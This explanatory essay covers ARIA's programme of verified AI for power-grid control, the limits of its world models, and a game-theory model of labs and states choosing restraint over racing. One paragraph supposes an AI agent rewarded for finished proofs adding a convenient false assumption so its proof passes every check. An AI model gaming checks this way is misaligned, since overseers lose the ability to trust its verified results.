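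A statement about a grid controller includes the whole world model, with thousands of facts about demand, weather and equipment. No library has a correct version to compare it with. Checking definitions is a concern even in mathematics, where a participant on Lean Zulip asked how the researchers knew their formal definitions matched what they meant. For a power station, a definition can match what the engineers meant and still be wrong if a relay in the field has a different setting.

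Suppose the proof limits the city's chance of a blackout to 0.1% a year while the world model holds, and there is a 0.9% chance a year that something the model excludes causes a blackout. The total is 1%, the figure used above. Much more computing might cut the proved part to 0.01%, but the total would still be 0.91%. To cut it further, engineers have to improve the model.

AI can also help with that by testing the model against past faults and looking for missing cases. It cannot make new evidence about rare events arrive faster, though. Data from many similar grids would help, but not with a surprise that affects all of them at once.

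Making proofs easier to produce also creates a new risk. An AI agent rewarded for finished proofs may find it easiest to add a convenient assumption, such as "no two lines fail in the same hour", and the proof would still pass every check. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proving, trust in the results depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit these carefully. The run-time monitoring in her plan may expose a false assumption, but probably too late to help in a collapse as fast as Spain's.

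### ARIA's game for laboratories and states

An operator can decide whether to adopt verified AI without considering what its competitors will do, but a state or AI laboratory that limits itself to verified AI may lose a race to one that doesn't. Appendix B of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) models this as a two-player game. Each player chooses either "safe design", which means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees for T years, or "mainstream" AI without that restriction. After T years, players who chose safe design are meant to have strong enough defences to use AI freely.

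Winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident is assumed to be worth 1, and an accident is assumed to be worth 0 to both players, whoever causes it.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | 50% |
| Chance of an accident with safe design | 0.6% |
| Chance that a safe player beats a mainstream one | 5% |
| Chance of winning if both make the same choice | 50% |
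| What the loser keeps if mainstream AI wins | 10% of the winner's value |
| What the loser keeps if safe design wins | 99% of the winner's value |
| Discount rate | 5.33% a year |

Safe design is worth less than mainstream AI because of what the player gives up during the T years. Let α₀ be the share of unconstrained AI's value that is available in those years, and let γ = 1/1.0533 be the value today of £1 a year from now. The share of the total value that safe design keeps is then

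α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

The term γᵀ is the share of the total value that comes after the T years. When T is 10, it is 59.5%, so a player who earned nothing for a decade would still keep that share. With α₀ = 16.9%, income during the decade adds almost 7 percentage points, which brings α to 66.3%.

If both players choose safe design, each wins half the time and loses very little by coming second. The expected payoff is

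0.994 × (0.5α + 0.5 × 0.99α) = 0.989α = 0.66

A player who chooses mainstream AI against a safe opponent wins 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident. In the other 5%, the safe opponent wins and shares the benefits. The payoff is

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99α = 0.475 + 0.049α = 0.51

The same method gives the other two payoffs.

| Own choice | Other player chooses safe design | Other player chooses mainstream |
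|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the other: if the other holds back, holding back yields 0.66 and racing 0.51, and if the other races, racing yields 0.28 and holding back 0.08. Both holding back (both-safe) and both racing (both-mainstream) are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that one rivalry can contain both games, since building nuclear weapons can be a prisoner's dilemma while using them is a stag hunt.

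### How little the income matters over ten years

Cooperation is an equilibrium when 0.989α is greater than 0.475 + 0.049α, so α must exceed about 0.505. At T = 10, α is at least 0.595 even if verified AI earns nothing. By this test, a ten-year period of restraint does not require the hundreds of millions of pounds a year that advocates expect.

Income affects the result only when restraint lasts more than about 13 years, because γᵀ then falls below 0.505. Verified AI has to provide about 9% of unconstrained AI's value if restraint lasts 15 years, 23% if it lasts 20, and 37% if it lasts 30. Dalrymple summarised the conditions as less than 15 years and more than 5% of the value, which is close but slightly too lenient near 15 years.

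He thought that people currently expected 30 years of research and 3% of the value, and hoped that a successful programme would change this to 13 years and 6%. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the shorter time. With 13 years and 3%, α would be 0.52 and cooperation would be an equilibrium. With 30 years and 6%, α would be 0.26 and both players would prefer a race to joint restraint. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race, also found that the time-scale matters. In that model, taking more risks in a long race would increase social welfare under some conditions.

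The value of α₀ also needs a correction, because both players can use mixed-integer programming and model predictive control without verified AI. The share that verified AI adds is

(safe − baseline) / (mainstream − baseline)

If mainstream AI is worth 100, safe design 17 and conventional optimization 10, this share is 7/90, or about 8% instead of 17%. This correction more than halves the apparent income from verified AI, but at T = 10 it lowers α only from 0.66 to 0.63. It may be slightly too large, since a big enough accident would also destroy the 10 from conventional optimization. The correction changes whether cooperation is an equilibrium only if restraint lasts between about 15 and 17 years.

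In the model, income also lowers how confident a player must be that its rival will hold back. With the payoffs above, safe design is the better choice only if the player thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to do so. This threshold rises to 63% with the corrected 8%, and to 70% with no income. Profitable verified AI would therefore make an agreement easier to reach, though the agreement could hold without the profits.

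### Accident risk and patience

The result depends much more on the assumed 50% chance of an accident. ARIA did not estimate this figure from evidence. It chose the figure as the least confident position between certain success and certain disaster. If p is the chance of an accident with mainstream AI, cooperation is an equilibrium only when

α > 1.01 × (1 − p)

At a 50% risk and T = 10, no income from verified AI is necessary. Verified AI has to provide 3% of unconstrained AI's value at a 40% risk, 28% at 30%, 53% at 20%, and 78% at 10%. The economic case for verified AI therefore matters most to players who think mainstream AI is fairly safe, and they would need far more than 17%.

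Patience, which the discount rate reflects, matters as much. The 5.33% rate was the US central bank's interest rate when ARIA wrote the thesis. The table gives the lowest accident risk at which cooperation is an equilibrium if restraint lasts ten years.

| Discount rate | No income | 8% of the value | 17% of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 5.33% | 41% | 38% | 34% |
| 15% | 76% | 70% | 63% |

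A state that cares about the distant future might use the 1% discount rate, which ARIA also considers. At that rate, it should be willing to hold back if its rival does, even if it thinks the risk of mainstream AI ending in disaster is only about 10%. Income hardly affects its decision. A laboratory whose investors want a 15% annual return would do the same only if it believed disaster was more likely than not. If it put the risk at 50% and had no income, it could wait only about five years.

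A laboratory may also expect to survive an accident that it causes. In ARIA's model, an accident leaves everyone with nothing, but a less severe, still serious accident could mostly harm other people, as a blackout does. If a laboratory kept a third of a winner's value after an accident, racing against a safe rival would be worth about 0.67 to it, slightly more than the 0.66 from joint restraint.

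Cooperation is also harder with more than two players. Suppose a laboratory has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of holding back, and one defector is enough to start a race. The chance that all five hold back is only 59%, barely above the 57% that the two-player game requires.

The model also assumes that the winner is generous, so that the loser under safe design keeps 99% of the winner's value. If the loser kept only half, α would have to exceed 0.66 instead of 0.505. At T = 10, the full 17% from verified AI would just be enough, but the corrected 8% would not. Agreements to share the benefits could therefore matter more to states than the savings from better grid control.

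### The economic objections

Dalrymple set out the main objections to his own programme. Many researchers thought that AI with quantitative guarantees would take too long or provide too little value compared with using frontier models directly. They also thought that even if it worked, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. He planned to answer them with the demonstration that ARIA has since cancelled.

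The objection that verification adds too little value is a strong one for operators. When a good unverified controller is paired with a cheap safety device, a proof often adds little, and an operator that bears only a fraction of the loss from a failure may ignore a proof that would benefit society. A successful demonstration would answer part of this objection, but it wouldn't make a company with capped liability pay for other people's losses beyond the cap.

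For states, the objection about time is more serious, because ARIA's model requires an end date but not the income. Faster AI progress may help, since AI can now do much of the proving. But it also makes restraint harder if mainstream AI becomes more valuable in the meantime, because the same verified controller then replaces a smaller share of the value a player gives up. ARIA's model omits this effect because it treats the yearly value of unconstrained AI as constant.

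Another objection is that the players won't coordinate at all, however good the payoffs are. The programme's newer goal of societal resilience, which Ammann sets out, needs less agreement between rivals. A country that installs a verified firewall protects its own power stations even if no other country installs one.
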